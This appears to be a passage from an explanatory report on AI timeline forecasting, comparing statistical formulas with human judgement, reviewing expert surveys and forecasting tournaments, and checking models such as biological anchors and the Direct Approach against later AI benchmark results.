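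The size of the final number therefore doesn't settle whether a product is fallacious. Critics have to identify a step that deserves a higher probability or a route the forecaster missed. The changes needed to bring Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's result into the judges' range look small when spread over their ten steps. Their probabilities have a geometric mean of 58%. A mean of 79% would give a final probability of 10%, the judges' lowest figure, and 92% would give 45%, their highest. In the almanac experiments, people often misjudged existing quantities by a factor of two or more, so it would be surprising if anyone could reliably tell a 58% step from a 79% one for a technology that does not exist yet.

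## Formulas against experts where outcomes can be counted

In fields where outcomes are soon known, researchers have often had a formula and a group of people predict the same cases, then compared both sets of predictions with what happened.

The psychologist Paul Meehl started this line of research in 1954 with the book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. By "clinical" he meant any prediction in which a person weighs the information in their head, whether or not the subject is medical. In a statistical prediction, also called a mechanical one, a formula combines the information. In the about 20 studies Meehl reviewed, the formulas nearly always did at least as well as the people. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that ten years later Meehl knew of only one study in which people had done better, and that another psychologist promptly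 disputed it.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than people on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and people in 6% to 16%. In about half, neither had a clear lead. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, by Grove and Meehl, accurately describes formulas as almost always equal or superior, but they tied with people about as often as they beat them. In these studies, the case for formulas is mainly that they rarely do substantially worse than people and cost little to use, rather than that they are much more accurate.

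### Why crude formulas work

Most of the formulas were linear, meaning they multiply each piece of information by a weight and add up the results. Researchers usually find the best weights by fitting the formula to past cases. Dawes wanted to know how much the weights mattered, so he collected studies that let him compare people with formulas whose weights nobody had fitted. Some formulas gave every item the same weight. In others, a computer picked the weights at random, and the researchers chose only whether each item counted for or against, so that better grades, for example, counted in a student's favour. The researchers first put all the items on a common scale, since adding a test score of 700 to a grade average of 3.5 would be meaningless.

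The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. The last column shows fitted weights, tested on cases the researchers had not used to fit them.

| What people and formulas predicted | People | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
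| Illinois students' grades (Illinois students predicting) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (Oregon students predicting) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters had given to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Equal weights beat the average person in all five studies, and random weights did at least as well as the average person. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) had already reported the result for random weights. Individually, only 5 of the 29 clinical psychologists who assessed the psychiatric patients did better than equal weights, and none did better than fitted ones. The evidence about the Oregon professors' ratings is more limited than the table suggests, because only 23 of the 111 students had comparable scores from the admissions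 committee.

Weights matter so little because two weighted sums of the same items usually put the cases in a similar order. Suppose X and Y are two unrelated measures on the same scale. The sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y give opposite priorities to the two measures, yet their correlation is 0.80. If the measures are positively related, the correlation is higher still. Adding several weak items also gives a better predictor than any one of them. If M items each have a correlation r with the outcome and a correlation q with one another, the correlation of their sum with the outcome is

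M × r / √(M + M(M − 1) × q).

For three items with r = 0.3 and q = 0.2, this is 0.44.

Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which information matters and in which direction, but bad at combining it. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded several features of each biopsy, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival.

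People predict less accurately than formulas partly because they are inconsistent. A person may give more weight to grades in one application and to letters of recommendation in the next, for no good reason. Researchers can remove this inconsistency by fitting a formula to the person's own past judgements and using it in the person's place. Dawes called this bootstrapping. In the Illinois study, the predictions of formulas that imitated the students had an average correlation of 0.50 with the grades, compared with 0.33 for the students' own predictions. Formulas with random weights did as well, at 0.51, so the improvement came from applying the same rule every time rather than from the students' particular weights.

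Dawes knew of one published exception, in which experts did better than formulas that imitated them. In 1976, 43 bank loan officers looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 companies, half of which later went bankrupt, and classified 74% of the companies correctly. The formulas classified 72% correctly. Another researcher reversed that result by rescaling the ratios, some of which had extreme values. Dawes added that using a single ratio, assets to liabilities, gave the correct classification 80% of the time.

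All of these comparisons gave the people and the formula the same information, in a form that a formula can use. Dawes found no study in which people did better than the formula under that condition. Outside the laboratory, forecasters often know things that the formula has no input for.

### Inflation

Economists have compared forecasts of inflation under those looser conditions, and the formulas have mostly been less accurate. Ang, Bekaert and Wei (2006) tested surveys against three kinds of statistical model, which predicted US inflation from its past values, from measures of economic activity, or from interest rates. The surveys were more accurate than all three. Faust and Wright (2013), in *Forecasting Inflation*, compared a larger set of methods and also found that surveys were more accurate, often by a wide margin.

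Faust and Wright also found a simple formula that did about as well as the surveys. It draws a smooth path from the survey's estimate of inflation in the current quarter to its long-run forecast. This suggests that the forecasters' advantage lay in knowing where inflation was and where it would settle, and that their judgement about the quarters in between added little. It doesn't show that formulas can replace forecasters, since people supply both ends of the path.

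Staff at the US Federal Reserve also mix models with judgement, and economists long thought they were the best forecasters of inflation. Chudik and Martínez García, in *Fed’s forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, compared 318 staff forecasts from 1980 to 2019 with the consensus of private forecasters. The staff did better early in the period, but private forecasters generally did better from the early 2000s. Over the whole period, the mean squared error was 1.63 for the staff and 1.58 for the private consensus, nearly a tie. The staff departed from recent experience more readily than private forecasters did, but this did not always make their forecasts more accurate. During a scare about falling prices in the early 2000s, some staff forecasts moved well away from the private ones and turned out wrong.

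Professional forecasters have their own models and see the results before they answer a survey. The inflation studies therefore compare formulas alone with people who can use both formulas and judgement. These studies are good evidence that judgement can add something to a model, but they provide little evidence about how well people forecast without one.

### COVID-19

In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) compared people with models more directly. Every week from October 2020 to March 2021, volunteers forecast how many cases and deaths each country would report over the next one to four weeks. They drew probability distributions on a website, and the researchers averaged them. The researchers compared the result with the median forecast of the models that other research teams had submitted, about five on average.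 They also ran two models of their own without adjusting the results.

The score for each distribution used several intervals around the forecast's median. An interval from l to u that should contain the truth with probability 1 − α gets a penalty equal to its width, u − l, plus 2/α times the distance by which the truth falls outside it. For example, an 80% interval for a milestone date that runs from 2027 to 2035 gets a penalty of 8 if the event happens inside it. If the event happens in 2038, the penalty is 8 + 10 × 3, or 38. An interval from 2027 to 2040 would have had a penalty of 13. The final score is a weighted average of these penalties and the error of the median, and lower is better.

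The table shows scores for forecasts made two weeks ahead, divided by the benchmark's score.

| Forecast | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (median of other teams' models) | 1 | 1 |
| Human crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Model that continues the current trend | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Model that calculates deaths from reported cases | – | 1.22 |

The crowd predicted cases more accurately than the models but deaths less accurately than the benchmark, probably because the two questions require different information. Case numbers depend on things that change suddenly, such as government restrictions, which people can read about in the news before they show up in the data. In November 2020, Germany entered a partial lockdown and tightened its criteria for testing. No method predicted that cases would stop rising, but the crowd adapted fastest afterwards. The trend model had no input for a lockdown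 and kept projecting exponential growth.

Deaths, by contrast, follow from cases that authorities have already reported. A model can calculate how many of those patients will die and after what delay, which is hard to do in one's head. The trend model forecast deaths from past deaths alone and performed worst, which shows how much case data help.

This explanation fits the timing, but Bosse and colleagues did not test it by keeping the news from some volunteers. The crowd was also small, with a median of six people per forecast, and the only two who took part every week were among the study's authors.

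The crowd was overconfident about cases. Its 90% intervals contained only 55% of the true values two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead. The models' intervals were also too narrow, but the trend model's widened quickly at longer horizons, while the crowd's barely widened. The crowd's central estimates were good, but it underestimated how fast uncertainty grows, which would be a serious fault in a forecast years ahead.

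*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) reports a less clear result from a follow-up with 90 participants in the United Kingdom in the summer of 2021. The combined human forecast of cases two weeks ahead scored 5% worse than the benchmark with errors measured in numbers of people, and 9% better with errors measured proportionally. Four weeks ahead, the models did better on both measures. The crowd's earlier disadvantage on deaths did not reappear, although 13 weeks of forecasts are too few to settle the matter.

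The British study also included a method that closely resembles a timeline model. Some participants forecast a parameter, the reproduction number (the average number of people each infected person infects), and a simulation's equations used it to calculate cases and deaths. Most people forecast cases about as well this way as they did directly, but the method's score for deaths was about twice as bad as the benchmark's.

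Participants could preview the cases that their guess implied, but not the deaths. They also couldn't change the model's fixed ratio of deaths to cases, although vaccination and a new variant were probably changing the real ratio at the time. The study can't separate the effect of the missing preview from that of the fixed ratio. Both problems can occur in a timeline model, where a sensible guess about a doubling time can produce a poor date if the equation is wrong. Forecasters who see the implied date before settling on a parameter may notice the error, but they can also more easily adjust the parameters to fit what they already believe.

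People may also forecast better relative to models when the subject is familiar. Bosse and colleagues cite earlier research in which people beat computer models at forecasting two US flu seasons, but did slightly worse than the models on an outbreak of chikungunya, a virus that was new to most of the Americas. People had many past flu seasons to draw on. AI automating a whole profession's work is more like the chikungunya outbreak, although one outbreak is very little evidence.

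### Trained and untrained intuition

Many of the people in Dawes's studies gave a quick overall impression, while the COVID-19 volunteers often did something more structured. Bosse and colleagues note that human forecasters commonly use simple models, such as calculating base rates or extending current trends. Calling both practices "intuitive" hides a difference that affects accuracy.

The best evidence for this comes from the geopolitical forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a country leaving the eurozone, mostly within the following year, and the organisers scored the forecasts once the outcomes were known. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock, 2016) reports an experiment in which the organisers gave randomly chosen volunteers a short course in probabilistic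 reasoning. The course taught them, among other things, to look for a comparison class of similar past events, consult statistical models and other people's views, update their forecasts, and review their mistakes.

The course lasted less than an hour. In each of four years, the people who took it had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than those who did not, which would lower a score of 0.20 to between 0.18 and 0.19. This improvement is close to the average advantage of formulas in the studies that Grove and colleagues pooled, although the two percentages measure different things. Practice and general reasoning ability were also associated with better scores, largely independently of the training.

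Forecasters who mentioned a comparison class when explaining their answers tended to be more accurate. This correlation may not be causal, since careful people may be more likely both to look up past cases and to get the answer right. The benefit of the whole course is better established because the organisers assigned it at random.

For AI timelines, how a model compares with intuition therefore depends partly on the kind of intuition. A forecaster who starts from how long comparable technologies took, and then adjusts, already uses part of what makes formulas work, unlike one who names a year because it feels right. The tournaments can't show how large the difference would be for a date ten years away, because the training was tested on short-term questions about familiar kinds of events.

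### What carries over to a single date

The studies of formulas had many similar cases with known outcomes, whereas an AI milestone will arrive only once, if at all. Dawes cited research showing that fitted weights need as many as 15 or 20 past cases per variable before they reliably beat equal weights. By that rule, the AI Futures Model, with 33 parameters, would need at least 495 past arrivals of the milestone, and Kwa's model, with eight, would need at least 120, but there have been none.

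Dawes partly addressed this problem by recommending equal weights, which need no fitting, for outcomes that nobody can measure in time, such as how fulfilled a student will be in their profession 20 years after graduating. Critics said that formulas might lose their advantage over judgement across such long periods. He replied that the distant future is harder to predict by any method, and that nobody had given a reason why judgement would deteriorate less than a formula. A modeller could say the same about AI timelines, and a critic who thinks intuition is better at long range should give a reason.

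But Dawes's formulas had two protections that timeline models lack. The first was that moderately wrong weights hardly changed how the formulas ranked students, as long as the direction of each effect was right. Getting the directions right isn't enough to date a milestone. In Lifland and Jurkovic's time-horizon model, a modest change in how fast the doubling times shrink could move the forecast date by almost two years.

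The way researchers scored the formulas also protected them. A correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall with the outcomes, but not whether they are too high or too low overall. If a formula predicted every student's grade exactly half a point too high, its correlation with the real grades would still be perfect. Dawes defended this measure because an admissions committee only has to pick the best applicants. With a single milestone there is nothing to rank, so if a model's dates are all five years too early, its forecast is off by five years.

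So neither the measured superiority of formulas nor the success of judgement with inflation and COVID-19 transfers to AI timelines. The inflation and COVID-19 forecasters returned to the same question every few weeks or months and soon learned how accurate they had been. Like the COVID-19 volunteers, AI forecasters have information that their models have no input for, but they get no such feedback on the date of a milestone.

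The advantage of consistency does carry over to AI timelines, because it depends on arithmetic and not on the subject. Suppose a forecaster's settled view of a date is five years off, and their answer also varies from week to week with a standard deviation of two years. Their typical error is √(5² + 2²), or 5.4 years. A formula that applied the settled view every time would reduce it to 5 years. Consistency therefore helps, but it can't correct a settled view that is wrong, which is probably the larger problem for AI timelines. A formula also makes only the calculation consistent, not the choice of inputs.

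Combining forecasts has an even firmer basis. If two people forecast different dates, the squared error of their average is always lower than the mean of their squared errors, by the square of half the difference between the forecasts. For example, forecasts of 2028 and 2036 average to 2032. If the event happens in 2030, the squared errors are 4 and 36, with a mean of 20, while the average's squared error is 4. If it happens in 2040, they are 144 and 16, with a mean of 80, while the average's is 64. The difference is 16 in both cases. Because this holds for any single event, whenever it happens, people can rely on it before they know any outcomes.

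The average can still be worse than the better of the two forecasts, as it is in the 2040 example. Whether it tends to beat both depends on how similar their errors are. When Chudik and Martínez García averaged the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts with the private ones, the mean squared error was 1.54, barely below the 1.58 of the private forecasts alone. Those figures imply a correlation of about 0.92 between the two sets of errors. If the errors had been uncorrelated, the average would have had a mean squared error of 0.80.

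Among the COVID-19 forecasts, the model that calculated deaths from cases was less accurate than the benchmark, but adding it to the benchmark would have improved the death forecasts, presumably because the two made different errors. Adding the crowd and the trend model made the death forecasts slightly worse at two weeks, though it improved the case forecasts by 10%. In *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, which covered 13 teams over ten weeks, combined forecasts did well but did not clearly beat every individual model. Ang and colleagues found little evidence that combining other methods with the inflation surveys improved on the surveys alone.

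Averaging two equally accurate forecasts multiplies their mean squared error by (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. That is a 4% reduction when ρ is 0.92 and a 25% reduction when ρ is 0.5. Averaging Kwa's model with the AI Futures Model would probably improve accuracy little, because the two are not independent. A forecast from someone who reasons from the history of other technologies could improve the average more, even if it were somewhat less accurate. But two forecasters who read the same reports and talk to the same people may share most of their errors, even if only one uses a model.

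## Surveys of experts and crowds who use no model

Most published AI timeline forecasts made without a model come from surveys, in which people give a year or a probability and don't have to explain how they reached it. Averaging thousands of answers cancels errors that go in different directions, but not an error that a question's wording causes in most respondents.

AI Impacts, a research project, has run four surveys since 2016 of people who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading AI journals. It asks them about two milestones: high-level machine intelligence, when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and full automation of labour, when machines can do the same for every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023. Their combined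 forecast gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

AI Impacts published the latest survey results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but the researchers answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the survey, gives the new dates. The table shows when each combined forecast reaches 50%.

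| Survey | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

### How the question shapes the answer

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Full automation of labour should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet each time respondents have put it more than half a century later. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the difference is so large, though they think the definitions and the form of the questions explain part of it.

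For high-level machine intelligence, AI Impacts asks about every task and tells respondents to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would adopt them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, uses wording from an older poll instead, describing it as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording makes the gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence and full automation look more reasonable than it is, because the last few professions might be very hard to automate and could take decades longer.

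AI Impacts also asked the question in two forms. As *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains, half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half estimated the chance that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. The two forms led to different forecasts in the surveys, although someone with a settled view should give consistent answers to both. For example, a person who expects the same chance of arrival every year, with an even chance within 30 years, would answer the first form with about 5, 30 and 100 years and the second with 21%, 37% and 60%, which all lie on the same curve.

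The simplest explanation is that most respondents have no such curve in mind and work out an answer when they read the question. "Every task" may remind an AI researcher of the tests machines keep passing, while "every occupation" may make them look for the job machines would find hardest. Support theory predicts that answers will depend on wording in this way. The surveys can't confirm what respondents were thinking, but the answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, look improvised because they are round numbers that double each time. The median respondent expected a 10% chance of full automation of labour in 50 years, 50% in 100 years and 90% in 200.

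The published dates also depend on how the analysts process the answers. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers and then averages the curves. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three answers. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. The average may also match nobody's opinion, as when one researcher gives a 90% chance by 2040, another gives 10%, and the average is 50%.

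Framing matters less when comparing surveys that used the same questions. The dates for both milestones became earlier in the 2023 survey and again in 2024, so researchers do seem to expect faster progress than they used to. The 2016 survey put high-level machine intelligence in 2061, and six years later the date had barely changed. It then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months before October 2023, although AI Impacts also invited authors from six conferences and journals for that survey instead of two. Even so, rewording the question changed the 2023 date by five times as much as this 13-year shift.

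Few of the people invited to these surveys respond. For the latest one, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers who expect rapid progress may be more likely to respond, which would make the forecast dates too early. But the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences. If those people expect faster progress than academics do, the dates will be too late. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates in 2023, but this doesn't rule out that people with unusual views about dates were more likely to respond.

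### An expert panel and a forecasting website

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. According to Portfolio, the median expert on the panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. The public expects even less progress on most questions. For example, the experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%.

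The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked panellists to predict what the panel itself will say in later years, and the answers are easy to misreport. The average expert thought that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a scenario of rapid progress. The institute first presented this figure as the probability of that scenario. A discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, records the correction. The expected share and the probability can differ, because an expert who was certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would also be certain that most would not.

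Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts. According to Epoch AI, its median date for artificial general intelligence in October 2022 was 2039, based on 314 forecasters, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2193. The median from that year's AI Impacts survey was about two decades later, although the two groups were not forecasting exactly the same milestone.

These groups' forecasts may differ from a model's for many reasons besides the method, because the groups answered different questions at different times. A better comparison would run a model on people's beliefs and then ask the same people for the date directly.

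### The same forecasters with and without a model

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 89 experts spent four months forecasting and debating possible catastrophes. Some of the questions were about spending on AI and the efficiency of its algorithms. Rose Hadshar and the institute later entered those answers into the Direct Approach, a timeline model that Epoch AI released in 2023.

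The Direct Approach estimates how much computing power it would take to train a language model whose scientific papers nobody can tell from a person's. Suppose an ideal reader would have to read k words to be 90% sure which of the two had written them. Human readers use evidence less efficiently, so they need φ times as many. The language model counts as transformative once

φ × k ≥ ψ,

where ψ is a threshold such as the length of a typical paper. If an ideal reader needs 1,000 words and a human reader needs ten times as many, the human needs 10,000 words, which is longer than many papers. Measurements of existing language models show how k grows with the computing power used in training, so the model can convert the threshold into a computing requirement. Each year better algorithms reduce the requirement, while more spending and cheaper chips increase the computing power that companies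 can afford. The forecast date is when the two meet.

Hadshar used Epoch's values for the inputs the tournament didn't supply, including φ and ψ. The table shows the results and the participants' growth rates as ranges. Algorithmic progress is in factors of ten per year.

| | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
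| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Model's median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Participants' own probability by 2070 | – | 3.75% | 16% |

Growth in spending affected the date most, followed closely by algorithmic progress. At mid-range values, Epoch's defaults for the two together multiply effective compute by about 3.6 a year, so a thousandfold increase would take about 5 years, before allowing for cheaper chips. The same increase would take about 13 years with the experts' inputs, which give a factor of about 1.7 a year, and about 18 years with the superforecasters', which give about 1.5.

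The participants' direct answers imply much later dates than the model did. Both groups thought transformative AI unlikely by 2070, which puts their median dates after that year, whereas the model's medians were 2065 and 2052. Their answers may be inconsistent with one another, or the participants may have allowed for obstacles that the model leaves out.

The participants' answers may have been inconsistent because few people can work out in their heads what a growth rate of 0.15 factors of ten a year implies for 2070, and the participants had not seen the date that the Direct Approach would compute from their answers. The superforecasters also contradicted themselves on a simpler question. An event can't be less likely to happen by 2100 than by 2070, but their median probability for transformative AI by 2100 was 2.75% during the tournament, and their median for the same event by 2070 was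 3.75% in a survey afterwards. The difference is only one percentage point, and some of them may have changed their minds between the two questions, but it suggests that their answers were imprecise.

If the direct answers and the growth rates are inconsistent, the growth rates could be the ones that are wrong, and there is reason to doubt them. The cost that superforecasters predicted for the largest training run in 2024 was below Epoch's estimate for 2023. The question about algorithms concerned the efficiency of image recognition, measured with a rarely updated table, and one of the lowest forecasts came from someone who was allowing for long periods without an update. If such answers understated the progress that participants expected, putting their actual expectations into the model would give an earlier date, further from their direct answers.

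The case for obstacles rests on the direct question's definition of transformative AI, which was a jump in world output to more than 15% above the highest level of any earlier year. World output has never grown that fast on record. For it to do so, AI that writes convincing scientific papers would still have to lead to new products, factories and robots, and governments and customers would have to accept them. The Direct Approach includes none of these steps because it ends at the point when the computing power is available.

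The obstacles would have to be strong for both the model's 53% and the superforecasters' 3.75% to be right. If such growth requires the AI that the model describes, the chance that this AI leads to it in time, given that the AI arrives, would have to be only 7%. Using the experts' forecast instead, the chance is about 25%. Slow adoption explains little of the gap. On the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 38% chance that the AI arrives by 2050, which leaves at least twenty years for the economy to respond. Even if no later arrival could affect output by 2070, the chance of rapid growth after an arrival by 2050 would have to be only about 10%.

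The participants may also have disagreed with parts of the model that nobody asked them about. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, changed φ and ψ to other values it found plausible, which pushed the median back by decades. Someone could therefore accept the growth rates and still coherently expect transformative AI long after 2065 if they thought it needed far more computing power. They could also reject the model's premise that an AI is as good at science as a scientist if its papers pass for a scientist's.

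The comparison shows that forecasts of AI's inputs can't be turned into these people's forecasts of its effects without further assumptions, and that those assumptions matter more than the growth rates. When the superforecasters' growth rates replace Epoch's, the probability by 2070 falls from 76% to 53%. The superforecasters' direct answer was another 49 percentage points lower. This does not prove that the participants were incoherent. Asking them how likely rapid growth would be after an AI had automated science would show how much of the remaining gap comes from obstacles they had in mind.

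### Starting beliefs and final beliefs

Epoch AI treats model results and human judgements as different kinds of evidence. In a 2023 review, its staff divided ten well-known forecasts into two groups. They called the model-based forecasts "prior-forming" because they provide a starting belief. They called the judgement-based forecasts "posterior-forming", or closer to a final belief, because people who make them can consider models along with everything else they know. Eight staff members then weighted the forecasts in each group by how much they trusted each one.

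| Forecast | Chance by 2050 | Median | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | |
| Biological anchors (computing power compared with brains and evolution) | 47% | 2052 | 50% |
| Semi-informative priors (an extension of Laplace's rule) | 11% | after 2100 | 28% |
| Phase transitions (past changes in how economies grow) | 8% | after 2100 | 16% |
| Insights (the rate of major discoveries) | 8% | after 3000 | 3% |
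| Brain emulation (simulating a human brain) | 25% | 2064 | 3% |
| Models combined | 27% | 2089 | |
| **Judgements** | | | |
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | 60% | 2043 | 40% |
| Metaculus | 63% | 2039 | 23% |
| Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model | 60% | 2040 | 17% |
| Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI | 44% | 2060 | 12% |
| AI Impacts survey of 2022 | 40% | 2059 | 8% |
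| Judgements combined | 57% | 2045 | |

In Epoch's review, the judgements gave earlier dates than the models, whereas in the tournament they gave later ones. Intuitive forecasts are therefore not always later than model-based ones, so a forecaster can't correct a model by adding a standard number of years. Much of the difference in the review comes from models that take the outside view and leave out recent progress in AI. The biological anchors model, which includes growth in computing power and better algorithms, had a median only seven years later than that of the combined judgements.

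Epoch took an average of the models' probabilities, weighting each by the chance that the model's assumptions are right. For the judgements, it took a weighted geometric mean of the odds, p/(1 − p), a common way to pool forecasters' opinions. The choice of method matters little for 2050, since applying the method for judgements to the models' probabilities gives about 24%, close to the 27% that Epoch reported.

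The weights given to each model matter more. One staff member gave biological anchors 83% of the weight and another gave it 14%. The first person's weights produce a combined forecast of roughly a 41% chance by 2050, while the second person's produce 16%. People choose these weights by unaided judgement, so averaging models doesn't remove intuition from the forecast.

The groups also overlap. Cotra's personal forecast came from an updated version of her model, and Samotsvety's dates had moved earlier partly because its members were giving more weight to inside-view models. Averaging such a forecast with the model behind it would count the same evidence twice.

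The AI Impacts survey had far more respondents than Samotsvety's eight forecasters, but Epoch's staff gave it one-fifth of the weight. They trusted Samotsvety and Metaculus because of their track records on questions that have since been resolved, but acknowledged that it was unclear how accurate Metaculus users' long-term AI forecasts were.

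## Forecasts of AI progress checked against events

By mid-November 2026, nobody had shown that an AI met the definition of an automated coder, let alone any later milestone, so the dates that models and surveys give for these milestones can't be scored yet. It is easier to check the quantities that lead up to a milestone, such as how fast algorithms improve, what AI systems score on tests, and how much AI speeds up research. A forecaster can be wrong about these and still be right about the date if the errors cancel out. But if a model's inputs turn out to be wrong, its date at least needs to be recalculated.

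### Models built on computing power

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, described in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI by comparing the task with biology. One anchor is the computation a human brain performs while growing up, and another is all the computation that evolution needed to produce the brain. Others are based on the computation needed to train a neural network about as large as a brain. Cotra weighted these estimates and projected when somebody could afford the computation, with a median of about 2050.

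Cotra's projection assumed that from 2025 on, the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, and spending would double every two years. Together, these rates multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year, while the rates Kwa used for early 2026 multiply it by 13. A millionfold increase would take about 15 years at Cotra's rate and a little over 5 at Kwa's.

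Most of the difference comes from software. Cotra assumed that algorithms improve by a factor of about 1.3 a year, while Kwa's figure is 5. The 2020 model's main fault was therefore a wrong value for a parameter that researchers could measure within a few years. The model also left out AI's help with AI research. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her own median to 2040, partly to account for this help. She had also adopted a somewhat lower bar for transformative AI, so part of the ten-year shift reflects a change in what she was forecasting.

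Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) includes AI's help with AI research. It divides research on software and chips into many tasks and estimates how much effective compute AI needs to do 20% of them and how much to do all of them. As effective compute grows from the first level to the second, AI does more of the research, which speeds up further growth. The model's forecast moved from about 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s because computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson had assumed. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034.

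So for Davidson's model, too, the known error is in the parameters. Correcting them doesn't show that the equations are right. The new dates resemble other recent forecasts, but those forecasts draw on the same data about computing power and algorithms. Testing the equations would require checking whether research speeds up as much as the model predicts when AI takes over a given share of the tasks.

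People were forecasting AI from the computing power of the brain long before Cotra. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. The only one of these dates that has passed, Moravec's 2010, was wrong. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think the overall record is surprisingly good compared with what most people would have said at the time, but selection affects that record because people are more likely to remember old forecasts that look plausible now.

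### Short-term forecasts by judgement

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) scores some of the near-term forecasts that experts and superforecasters made in the 2022 tournament. Three of the questions asked how well AI would do by the middle of 2025 on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY). A fourth asked when AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results.

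| Result in 2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, those probabilities give Brier scores of about 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, both far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% guess would have scored. Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions. The four errors probably have a common cause, so they are weaker evidence than four independent errors. They are consistent with the low growth rates the same people gave for spending and algorithms, which made the Direct Approach's dates later.

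The superforecasters had better records from earlier tournaments but did worse here than people who knew the subject. Epoch AI's staff had given Samotsvety and Metaculus extra weight for their records on other questions, and this result is a reason to check whether such records predict accuracy on AI. It doesn't show whose forecast for 2070 to believe, because the institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and the long-term risks they expected. In 2026 the institute concluded from newer benchmark results that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

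On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, so one doubling in the remaining ten months would reach her median. At the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would be about 32 hours at the end of the year, and at one doubling every four months, about 68. That February, Cotra called her January forecasts about software engineering much too conservative, and her new guess for the time horizon was more than 100 hours.

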